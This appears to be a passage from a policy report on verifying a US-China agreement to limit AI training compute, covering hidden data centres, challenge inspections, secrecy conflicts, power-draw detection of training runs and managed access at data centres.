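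Developers train an AI model by running a vast number of calculations on specialised chips. MIRI's draft would ban training runs of more than 10^24 calculations and require monitoring of those above 10^22. DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of early 2025, needed about four times the upper limit. Countries would also have to put under monitoring any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. A government that wanted to cheat would leave a data centre off its list.

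A large data centre would be much easier to find than a chemical stockpile. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably spot sites that use more than 10 megawatts (enough for about 10,000 H100s), mainly by their cooling equipment. They cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide use that much power. The smaller the site, the more ordinary it looks. The last column of the table shows how long each site would take to reach the draft's upper limit, using Scher and colleagues' assumptions about chip speed.

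| Size of site, in H100s | What someone might notice from outside | Time to reach 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | A very large building and power supply | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | Cooling towers or big chillers on a fairly small building | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 12 days |
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 4 months |
| 16 | Nothing distinctive | 2 years |

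A site with 1,000 H100s could therefore reach the limit in less than two weeks while looking like the back of a hospital. Governments could also disguise bigger sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars on evading verification. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. They think investigators could trace most of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners but might fail to account for about a million.

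The problem would grow over time. Scher and colleagues cite research showing that the number of calculations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a project that needs 10,000 chips today would need only about 1,100 two years from now, and satellites would probably miss it.

Satellites also cannot show what the chips inside a building are doing, so a data centre running a legal chatbot may look exactly like one training a forbidden model. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), argues that this makes it hard for one country to check another's computing without its cooperation.

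Chip tracking, the best reason to doubt the need for challenge inspections, would make them less important but not unnecessary. Only a handful of companies make the most important parts, so inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that, if this worked, inspectors would need to hunt for hidden sites only once, when the agreement began. Chemical inspectors never had this advantage. But somebody would still have to find the chips that countries already owned, and a government that planned to cheat would have hidden some before it signed.

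Inspectors could enter a data centre and count its chips without new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspections, including surprise ones, as possible now. The difficulty is getting governments to allow them.

### Would the same rules apply to both countries?

As written, MIRI's draft is stricter than the chemical treaty. Any member with credible information could request a challenge inspection. Once the request was approved, the suspected country would have 24 hours to open the site, compared with up to five days for an undeclared site under the chemical treaty. During those 24 hours, officials from another country could search vehicles and people leaving the site. Inspectors under the chemical treaty may not search people.

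But under MIRI's draft, an inspection could begin only with the unanimous approval of an Executive Council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China. Either could therefore veto an inspection of its own territory, whereas the chemical treaty gives the suspected country no vote. The draft would also require the suspected country to approve the inspectors and would limit each country to 20 challenge inspections a year.

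The United States and China would therefore be the only members with a right to refuse inspections. Scher and colleagues defend the council's membership as reflecting the two countries' power, and do not say that they included the veto to protect secrets. Although they believe that superintelligence could cause human extinction, their proposal still lets the two leading powers refuse inspections of their undeclared sites.

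The proposal was much stricter about declared sites. American and Chinese inspectors would both be present at any data centre where a large training run was planned, and either side could stop the run from starting.

Rules can be openly unequal when one country has something that another needs. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes visits to data centres that hold restricted American chips, where inspectors would compare the chips' serial numbers with those reported to the US government. A foreign buyer might accept these visits to get the chips, even though it would gain no right to inspect American data centres. The method would be much less useful against China, which makes some of its own AI chips and would have no reason to let Americans count them without getting something in return.

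Rival powers have sometimes accepted equal inspections of their most sensitive factories. Under the 1987 missile treaty, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) describes this arrangement in a study of 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties. In treaties between two countries, the parties almost always inspected each other directly instead of relying on an international organisation.

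At Votkinsk, however, both governments had agreed in advance on the site and what the inspectors could do there. The inspectors stayed mostly at the gate, and the Soviet Union did not have to worry that they would ask to visit another factory. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?*, which draws on the same collection of treaties, found that challenge inspections were concentrated in agreements with many members and an international inspectorate. An agreement between only the United States and China could copy the Votkinsk arrangement at known data centres, but it would have much less precedent for searching undeclared ones.

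### What secrets would inspectors find?

An AI company's most valuable secret may be its model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. Someone who copies them has the model without paying to train it. The largest models have trillions of weights. At two bytes each, a trillion fit on a two-terabyte drive small enough to put in a pocket. MIRI's draft would forbid inspectors to remove data or storage devices from sites where they monitor training, but a government would still be nervous about letting inspectors near the machines.

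Inspectors could learn a training method without taking anything. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most modern chatbots, cut the calculations needed for training by a factor of about seven, or roughly two years of ordinary progress. An expert might remember an idea like that after reading the right few pages of code. The draft would give international staff supervised access to all the code and data for monitored training runs.

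Some of the confidential information at a data centre belongs to the operator's customers or the people they serve. A hospital may use an AI service to summarise patients' records, and a ministry may use one to draft letters. Inspectors who examined what the chips were processing might see both, and the operator might have no right to disclose either.

The most sensitive material would be military and intelligence work. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that the same chips might serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Inspectors checking only whether a company had exceeded a training limit could also learn how quickly the country could put its chips to military use, where it had shortages and which sites did secret work.

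Harack and colleagues call this conflict between openness and security the central political challenge for some of the agreements they studied. They assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for sensitive purposes, and that a future treaty might have to cover those uses.

AI inspections could create a harder conflict between verification and secrecy than chemical inspections did. A secret aircraft near a chemical inspection had nothing to do with what the inspectors were looking for, so the host could cover it. At a data centre, inspectors may have to examine the calculations the host wants to hide in order to find out whether the chips are training a forbidden model.

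Counting the chips and measuring their use would reveal less. Daley argues that even this information could be valuable, because a rival could combine it with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific publications to work out when a company was running its experiments. A government would also have to consider what a rival's future AI systems might learn from old records. Daley does not test the argument, and British officials did protect a nuclear weapons building during their practice inspections. But they were hiding objects in rooms, which does not show that a company could hide the details of a computation.

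Andersson Sundén and colleagues worry about recruiting and keeping qualified AI inspectors. They report that inspectors at the chemical and nuclear agencies earn between $80,000 and $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Companies would also have reason to worry about inspectors leaving, because one who joined a competitor would take along everything learned during earlier visits.

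Some researchers think preparation could make all this manageable. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), Baker concluded that the foreseeable problems of checking AI could be reduced to a level that nuclear inspectors had handled successfully, provided that affordable ways were developed to check chips without exposing secrets. Harack and colleagues judged that countries could not yet verify limits on what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious work. If they are right, by the early 2030s the United States and China would have less reason to weaken the rules than they have now.

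### Which country has more to lose?

Even if both countries had the same inspection rights, Chinese inspectors in an American laboratory would probably learn more than American inspectors in a Chinese one, because the United States appears to be ahead in AI. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States alone stopped developing AI, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the former National Security Council official Chris McGuire said in the autumn of 2026 that the United States was still ahead, but that China was close enough to believe it could catch up. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement they propose would give up the American lead and could leak sensitive information.

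This difficulty was smaller with chemical weapons. Mustard gas was an old weapon, and neither superpower was likely to gain a decisive advantage by learning how the other made it. The Americans were mainly protecting secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. With AI, inspectors might expose what gives the leading country its advantage, so American officials could have an even stronger reason to resist than they had in 1991.

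Daley argues that a country with a clear lead that it expected to last would have little reason to join even a modest agreement to monitor large training runs. The country behind would welcome the warning that monitoring would provide. An agreement is more plausible when neither government is sure that a temporary lead will bring a lasting advantage. McGuire's description of a close race fits that condition fairly well, though each government might still believe that it was about to pull ahead.

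China would have its own reasons to resist. Inspectors who visited its data centres could see how many chips its factories were producing and how well they worked. They might also find American chips imported in breach of US export controls. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* mentions the 2026 indictment of three men linked to the server manufacturer Super Micro for allegedly conspiring to smuggle chips to China. If inspectors recorded serial numbers, the United States might be able to trace and close other smuggling routes. China could lose this supply of chips even if it had obeyed every limit in the AI agreement.

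A shared fear of AI could outweigh these losses. If leaders in both countries came to believe that superintelligence might kill everyone, they would care less about keeping a six-month lead and more about catching a secret project. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders who understood the danger would act, but admit that the political will does not exist yet. The secrets would also still be valuable, and a president terrified of a Chinese superintelligence might fear that revealing them would help China build one.

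### Would the quarrel over private companies return?

The 1984 American draft of the convention let private companies refuse inspectors, which the Soviet Union thought unfair because its own factories were state-owned. If the United States used the same wording in an AI agreement, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could turn inspectors away.

Unlike the Soviet Union, China could claim the same exemption for many of its leading AI developers, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, because they are privately owned. American negotiators would probably answer that the Chinese government has so much power over its companies that private ownership means little. Chinese negotiators could reply that American AI companies also work for their government. Under the revised American wording of 1986, which covered any company that supplied goods or services to a government, a developer that sold its chatbot to the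 Pentagon would have had to admit inspectors.

The final chemical treaty avoided this argument by covering public and private sites alike. MIRI's draft takes the same approach. Each government would have to stop anyone in its territory from exceeding the limits, and large data centres could stay in private hands if they accepted monitoring. Nobody would need to decide whether Alibaba was independent of the Chinese state.

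The argument could still come up again when inspectors arrived. Scher and colleagues note that the United States already stations government inspectors at private nuclear power plants, and that slaughterhouses cannot operate without them. These are good precedents for regular monitoring of declared data centres, since the owners would know what to expect. A challenge inspection would instead begin with an accusation, possibly from China. An American company could demand a warrant in court, and a judge might need longer than the 24 hours in MIRI's draft. A Chinese company would be much less likely to defy its government this way, so officials in Beijing might see an American judge's decision as a refusal by the American government.

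AI companies may also be less helpful than chemical companies were. The chemical industry supported a ban on weapons that most of its members did not make. A strict AI agreement would prevent the leading developers from building the products they compete to sell. They would have a commercial reason to oppose the agreement itself, and could cite the risk to their secrets in arguing against it.

### Could inspectors arrive in time?

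A government can drive hidden chemical shells away overnight, but it cannot easily move 10,000 chips with their power supply and cooling equipment. If inspectors reached an undeclared data centre a day or two after an accusation, most of the hardware would probably still be there. Under MIRI's draft, the data centre's existence would be enough to prove a violation.

Evidence of what the chips had been used for could disappear much faster. The operators could erase the records and send a copy of the finished model over the internet to another city or country, where it would survive the destruction of the original data centre. Daley warns that detecting a forbidden training run after someone has copied the model "provides information, not a warning".

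A hidden site with 10,000 H100s could reach MIRI's upper limit in 28 hours, only slightly longer than the draft would give a government to admit inspectors. In the five days the chemical treaty allows, the site could complete four such runs. A run at a hundred times the limit would take it almost four months, giving intelligence agencies more time to notice and inspectors more time to act.

This need for speed makes the reciprocity problem worse. To catch a violation in progress, inspectors need quick access or continuous monitoring, and both reveal more about an honest country's work than an occasional visit does. A seven-day delay, which the United States requested for chemical inspections in 1991, could make AI inspections useless against a short training run.

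Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest relying mainly on continuous monitoring of indicators such as electricity use and chip exports. Unusual computing activity would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so no government would have to accuse another. They propose this because countries tend not to request inspections when the suspected violator has a powerful protector. An automatic trigger could ease the fear of retaliation that may have discouraged requests under the chemical treaty.

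Automatic triggers would not make the United States or China more willing to open secret sites. A sudden rise in electricity use at an American intelligence agency's data centre could lead to an inspection even if no foreign government suspected anything. Neither country could any longer avoid inspections by persuading its rival not to request them. The two governments might therefore accept automatic triggers for ordinary commercial data centres but demand exceptions for military ones, which would give a violator good reason to put its forbidden project in a military data centre.

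### What have the two governments accepted?

Neither the United States nor China has publicly offered anything like the open invitation of 1984. At a summit in September 2026, President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the first meeting would take place by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

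The Chinese government welcomed the talks. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said they rested on respect, fairness and reciprocity, and that the United Nations should have a central role in governing AI. Reciprocity in talks is easy to accept, because each side chooses what to say. Guo's reported remarks did not mention inspections.

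Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the two countries were establishing the warning channel and expected to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes him as saying the work had begun. Exchanging testing methods could help both countries without letting either examine the other's models, but neither government would learn whether the other had a secret data centre.

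The Trump administration has also doubted whether China would keep to a limit. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) quotes Vice President JD Vance's answer to a question about pausing dangerous AI development. He said he did not know, and asked whether China would pause if the United States did. Reliable inspections could address this doubt, though Vance was not proposing them.

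At home, American companies have accepted some outside scrutiny. On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary commitment to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company is supposed to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the accord does not create a common auditor appointed by the government or require a single testing method. Trump praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing", according to ABP Live's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' AI Accord*.

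The accord shows that AI companies will let some outsiders check their safety controls, but it is weak evidence that they would admit inspectors chosen by an international body, let alone by China. A company can negotiate a contract with its own auditor to protect its secrets, and look for another auditor if it is unhappy, but it could do neither with a treaty inspector.

McGuire thought the September summit's limited results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow. Even the warning channel could run into a small version of the reciprocity problem. To receive useful warnings, each government would have to give them, which might mean admitting that one of its own systems had broken into a foreign computer and explaining how. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the channel's survival would depend on how well it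 protected sensitive information. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek news report, noted after the summit that the two governments had not yet made clear which incidents they would report or what information they would share.

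## Could managed access protect secrets at an AI data centre?

Managed access could hide much of what an AI company wants to protect, but might leave inspectors with too little evidence. A forbidden training run is a calculation, so inspectors could not see it by walking past the machines. To find one, they would probably need recording equipment that both sides had accepted and installed before any accusation.

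### What inspectors would have to prove

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes challenge inspections, like the OPCW's, at sites that may have exceeded a computing limit. Suppose the limit is 10^24 calculations for any one training run, as in MIRI's draft. Suppose also that a company has declared a data centre with 1,000 racks (the metal cabinets that hold servers), each with 32 H100 chips. The company sells a chatbot and does some work for its country's intelligence agency. A rival government believes 100 of the racks are training a forbidden model.

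At the speed Scher and colleagues assumed, those 3,200 chips would reach the limit in a little under four days. To prove a violation, inspectors would have to show that the racks were training a model rather than answering customers' questions, that they were all working on the same run, and that the run had passed the limit. They could look for four kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it could show | What else it could reveal |
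|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips | The most computing the site could have done | How much computing the country could mobilise |
| Power use | Roughly how hard the chips worked, and perhaps whether they were training | When the company runs large experiments and how often its equipment fails |
| Network layout | How many chips could train one model together | How the company designs its clusters, and their bottlenecks |
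| Job records | What the chips did, if the records are honest | Training methods, customers' data and secret government work |

The chip count would reveal the fewest secrets but provide the weakest evidence of whether the company complied. All 32,000 chips working together could reach the limit in about nine hours, so the count would show only that the company could have broken the rule. Its job records might show whether it did, but they contain nearly everything the company wants to protect, and the company could have altered them.

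An innocent company has the harder task of proving that a forbidden run never happened. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes compute accounting, in which the company shows that every job was legal and that together the jobs used all of the site's capacity. The accounts would have to be very accurate, because the forbidden run would take only about 1.2 per cent of what the imaginary site could do in a month. Chemical inspectors had the same problem with material accounts.

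A higher limit would be much easier to check. A run of 10^26 calculations would occupy the whole site for about five weeks, too long for any company to explain away as a small discrepancy. Governments worried about their secrets would therefore have a reason to prefer a higher limit, even if a lower one were safer.

### What a power meter could show

An inspector can clamp a meter onto a power cable without touching the computers, and the company cannot fake the reading with software. But the energy a calculation uses depends on the numbers, their format and the chip's voltage, all of which the company controls. It could do its declared work with less energy and use the energy it saved for a secret run.

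Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much computing a company could hide this way. If energy is the only constraint, the most it can hide, as a share of the machine's capacity, is:

β = h × (r_hi − r_lo) / r_cov + ΔE / (r_cov × C_max)

Here h is the share of capacity that the declared work uses, and r_hi and r_lo are the most and least energy that a declared calculation can use. r_cov is the least energy that a hidden calculation can use, ΔE is the uncertainty about the energy used for cooling and other overheads, and C_max is the machine's capacity. The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

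Kimpson and colleagues measured these quantities on A100s, an older Nvidia chip, and got a worst-case β of 1.16. β can exceed 1 because the hidden work may use a simpler number format that runs twice as fast. The 1.16 figure is a cautious upper bound, but they also found a schedule with a β of at least 0.41. Under the strictest conditions they considered, which included letting inspectors rerun the declared work, β fell to 0.059. Even that is almost five times the share of a month's capacity that the imaginary company would need.

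Inspectors might do better by looking for regular swings in power use. In a large training run, the chips calculate together and then exchange results, about once a second, which makes their power use rise and fall. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), the same three researchers tested a detector on simulated data with at least two meter readings a second. The detector found at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

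They then tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm, and only large variations in the amount of work per step helped much. The best version hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute recordings, but a full day's recording still exposed 87 per cent of the runs. In a small experiment, the disguise also increased the computing needed to train an equally good model by 93 per cent.

These results come from a model of a data centre, and real data centres may be messier. A company could install a large battery between the chips and the meter to smooth out the rhythm. Some permitted work, including training below the limit, also has a regular rhythm. Inspectors could use the detector to learn that the company was training something, but they would still need to find out how large the run was.

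A meter closer to the chip picks up more detail. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200 chip and took ten million readings a second. From five-second recordings, their software distinguished between training, running finished models and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy. They also disguised training in four ways, which slowed it by 28 to 69 per cent. An improved detector caught three of the disguises at least 99 per cent of the time. It caught the fourth 48 to 88 per cent of the time, and at least 98 per cent after they added a rule.

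A host would have good reason to fear such a probe, because attackers have used similar signals to recover a model's design and weights and to reconstruct users' text. One answer is to give inspectors a coarser signal. Gargiulo and Kulp found that their detector lost little accuracy when they reduced the number of readings by a factor of 256. This is the closest equivalent to putting a sheet over a machine, though somebody would have to test whether the coarser signal still revealed secrets.

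Chips also measure their own power use and temperature. Rahman and Tajdari's *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses these readings to look for training. According to Gargiulo and Kulp, the method averaged 98.2 per cent accuracy across twenty kinds of disguise, but only 42.6 per cent against the hardest. Its bigger weakness is that the company's own software supplies the readings, so a company that was cheating could replay readings from a legal job.

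### Covers, records and exits

Covers would still protect some secrets at a data centre. A sheet could hide an unusual cooling system while inspectors counted the racks around it. But inspectors could not tell what a server was calculating by looking at it, even if it was uncovered.

The company could also send its chips to the inspectors. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) suggests removing the storage from selected servers and sending the servers to a neutral site. Inspectors there would check the chips' serial numbers, read their activity logs and look for signs of tampering, so the company would not have to admit foreigners to its building. This would be much harder in chemical inspections, because reactors are difficult to ship.

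*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends building AI data centres away from military installations and ordinary data centres, so that hosts have less to hide. This would protect secrets that would otherwise be at the same site, but not the imaginary company's intelligence work, which runs on the chips that inspectors want to check.

Limiting access to records is more promising. Chemical inspectors can use instruments that identify only the substances on the treaty's lists. At a data centre, a program could check the job records and report only one agreed fact, such as whether any run had passed the limit. Both sides would have to trust the program, and the inspectors would also need a way to know that the records were genuine.

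The chemical treaty's rules on departing vehicles would be far too slow for a data centre, where the important exits are optical cables. Someone could send out a model with a trillion weights in less than three minutes over one 100-gigabit-per-second link, a common type at the edge of a data centre. Monitoring of the cables would have to be permanent, and guards would still have to stop people carrying out storage drives.

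*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes a way to monitor the cables without reading what passes through them. A device would turn all the traffic into hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters the data, and send only the hashes to the inspectors, while the company kept the data. If inspectors later challenged a record, the company would have to send a secure facility the data that matched the hash for checking. If inspectors challenged 3,200 records at random, they would have a 96 per cent chance of catching a company that had misreported one record in a thousand.

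The company could watch the hashes leave and confirm that nothing else went with them. This is only a design so far, though its developers think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. The device would make it hard to get the results of a secret run out of the building, but would not directly stop the run. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) adds that such devices must intercept all or almost all communication to be effective.

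### Choosing racks at random

Random selective access suits a data centre well because it has many similar racks, whose boundaries the host cannot easily redraw. If 100 of the 1,000 racks serve the prohibited run and inspectors check 20 at random, they have about an 88 per cent chance of checking at least one of those 100. The table uses the same formula as for the British building.

| Racks serving the prohibited run, out of 1,000 | Chance of finding it if inspectors always recognise it | Chance if they recognise it in half the racks |
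|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 10% |
| 50 | 65% | 40% |
| 100 | 88% | 64% |
| 200 | 99% | 88% |

These figures assume that the host cannot predict which racks inspectors will choose, or move the work once it learns their choice. Above all, they assume that the work is still running when inspectors reach the rack and that the inspectors can recognise it. If the company has paused the run, the chance of finding it falls from 88 per cent to zero.

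A violator could use only ten racks and take about five weeks instead of four days. Against a single challenge inspection, this would cut the risk of exposure from 88 to 18 per cent. Regular inspections would remove most of the advantage, because a slower run would face more of them. Shavit calculated that slowing a run improves the violator's chance of escape by less than 5 per cent if inspectors keep sampling.

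He also proposed a way to detect work that has already stopped. At random moments, about once every ten days, each chip would save a copy of the model weights in its memory and record a hash of them. An inspector who later examined the chip would find a trace of the run. To catch a run with probability p, inspectors would have to sample at least s chips in each inspection period:

s = [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H / aTC) × (1 − e^(−f × Tm)))] × (Tm / T)

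H is the limit on calculations, a is the number of calculations a chip can do per day, C is the number of chips the company owns and T is the length of the run in days. Tm is the length of an inspection period in days, and f is the number of copies a chip saves per day. The fraction H / aTC is the share of the company's chips that the run needs, and the bracket after it is the chance that a given chip has saved at least one copy during the period. The formula applies to runs that reach at least twice the limit, since a run that stopped just past the limit would leave few incriminating copies.

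For a company with 100,000 H100s, inspectors would need about 2,980 samples a year to have a 90 per cent chance of catching training runs the size of the one for Google's PaLM model, which took 2.6 × 10^24 calculations. For runs about fifty times larger, they would need only 60. But hundreds of thousands of the chips already sold when Shavit wrote may lack the necessary security features, and he had no reliable way to tell training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Some chips would have to be exempt until somebody solved that problem.

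*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests an even narrower inspection, in which inspectors check randomly chosen chips or racks only for tampering with the remote monitoring equipment. They would learn very little about the company's work, but the equipment would have to be able to detect violations on its own.

### Why delay matters differently

A computation leaves no trace unless somebody has arranged to record it, whereas making nerve agent leaves chemical residue. With a day's notice, the imaginary company could pause its run, move the half-trained model elsewhere and load its chatbot onto the 100 racks. It could resume the run after the inspectors left, having lost only a few days.

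Shortening the notice from five days to one would help less than it would in a chemical inspection, because an operator can remove the digital evidence in a few hours. The hardware left behind might be enough to prove a violation at an undeclared data centre, but at a declared site the hardware is legal, so proving a violation depends almost entirely on showing what the chips were doing.

With AI, delay could therefore damage more evidence at declared sites than at undeclared ones, whereas the reverse is true of chemical weapons. Permanent recorders would reduce this problem. If inspectors already held the previous month's power readings and hashes, the company could not erase them by pausing a job. A treaty could then give the company several days to cover equipment and lock up papers, much as the United States wanted in 1991, and inspectors would still have the main evidence. A company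 that disconnected a recorder would leave a suspicious gap in the data. But governments would have to agree to the recorders in peacetime and leave them running, and they may find that harder to accept than an inspection that might never happen.

### Checking the work without seeing it

Records from a meter or cable can show that something needs explaining, but somebody still has to check the company's explanation. Confidential Computing, a security feature already available on some AI chips, is one way to do this without exposing secrets. As *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes it, the company and the inspectors each supply encrypted data to a program that both have examined. The chip runs the program without showing either side the other's data, then signs the result to prove which program produced it.

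The UK AI Security Institute piloted this method with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy technology group, to run confidential safety tests. The pilot shows that the method can work between willing partners, but it is much weaker evidence that it would work against a government trying to cheat. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that skilled attackers could probably break the current versions. A country might also distrust chips that its rival had designed.

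The tests would create a small managed-access problem. The company could prepare for the inspectors' questions if it read them in advance, but without reading them it couldn't be sure that the test program wouldn't steal something. The program could address this by returning only "pass" or "fail", which is one bit of information, compared with the trillions of bits in a large model's weights.

Inspectors could also check the company's account of a training run by repeating part of it. Shavit would require companies to keep the data, settings and intermediate weights from each run. A trusted computer could then test whether these records led to the weights saved on the chips. Repeating a whole run would take as much computing as the original, and the results may not match exactly because of small differences between machines. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still classes proofs of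 this kind as needing research and development.

The two sides would also have to agree on where to do the checking. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that both countries have verified, possibly on neutral ground. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper, would instead keep all copies of confidential data, even encrypted ones, at the company's site. A company would probably prefer that, but inspectors would then have to make sure that nobody rewired the equipment between visits. The paper's design could in principle use off-the-shelf parts.

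None of these systems is ready to police a treaty between rivals. In the meantime, inspectors could interview staff, and governments could protect whistleblowers, without any new technology. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cautions that the effectiveness of these measures would depend on how many people knew about a violation, how loyal they were and how well they could lie.

Daley doubts that better technology alone would solve the problem. A host that fears spying will release less data, which leaves its rival less certain and more inclined to demand access. Better analysis can make up for some of the missing data, but it also lets the rival learn more from the data the host does release. He wants the two countries to test in advance what each monitoring method reveals, including when someone repeats a query many times or combines the answers with other information. Researchers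 have measured such leaks in six limited tasks, but not across a whole inspection system facing a hostile state.

Governments would also have to decide how much doubt to accept. In 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban, and the Soviet Union offered three. Daley points out that neither number came from a seismologist. Negotiators could have a similar argument over how many racks to check. Checking 43 racks instead of 20 would raise the chance of reaching the prohibited run from 88 to 99 per cent, but the host could object that it had to expose more than twice as many machines.
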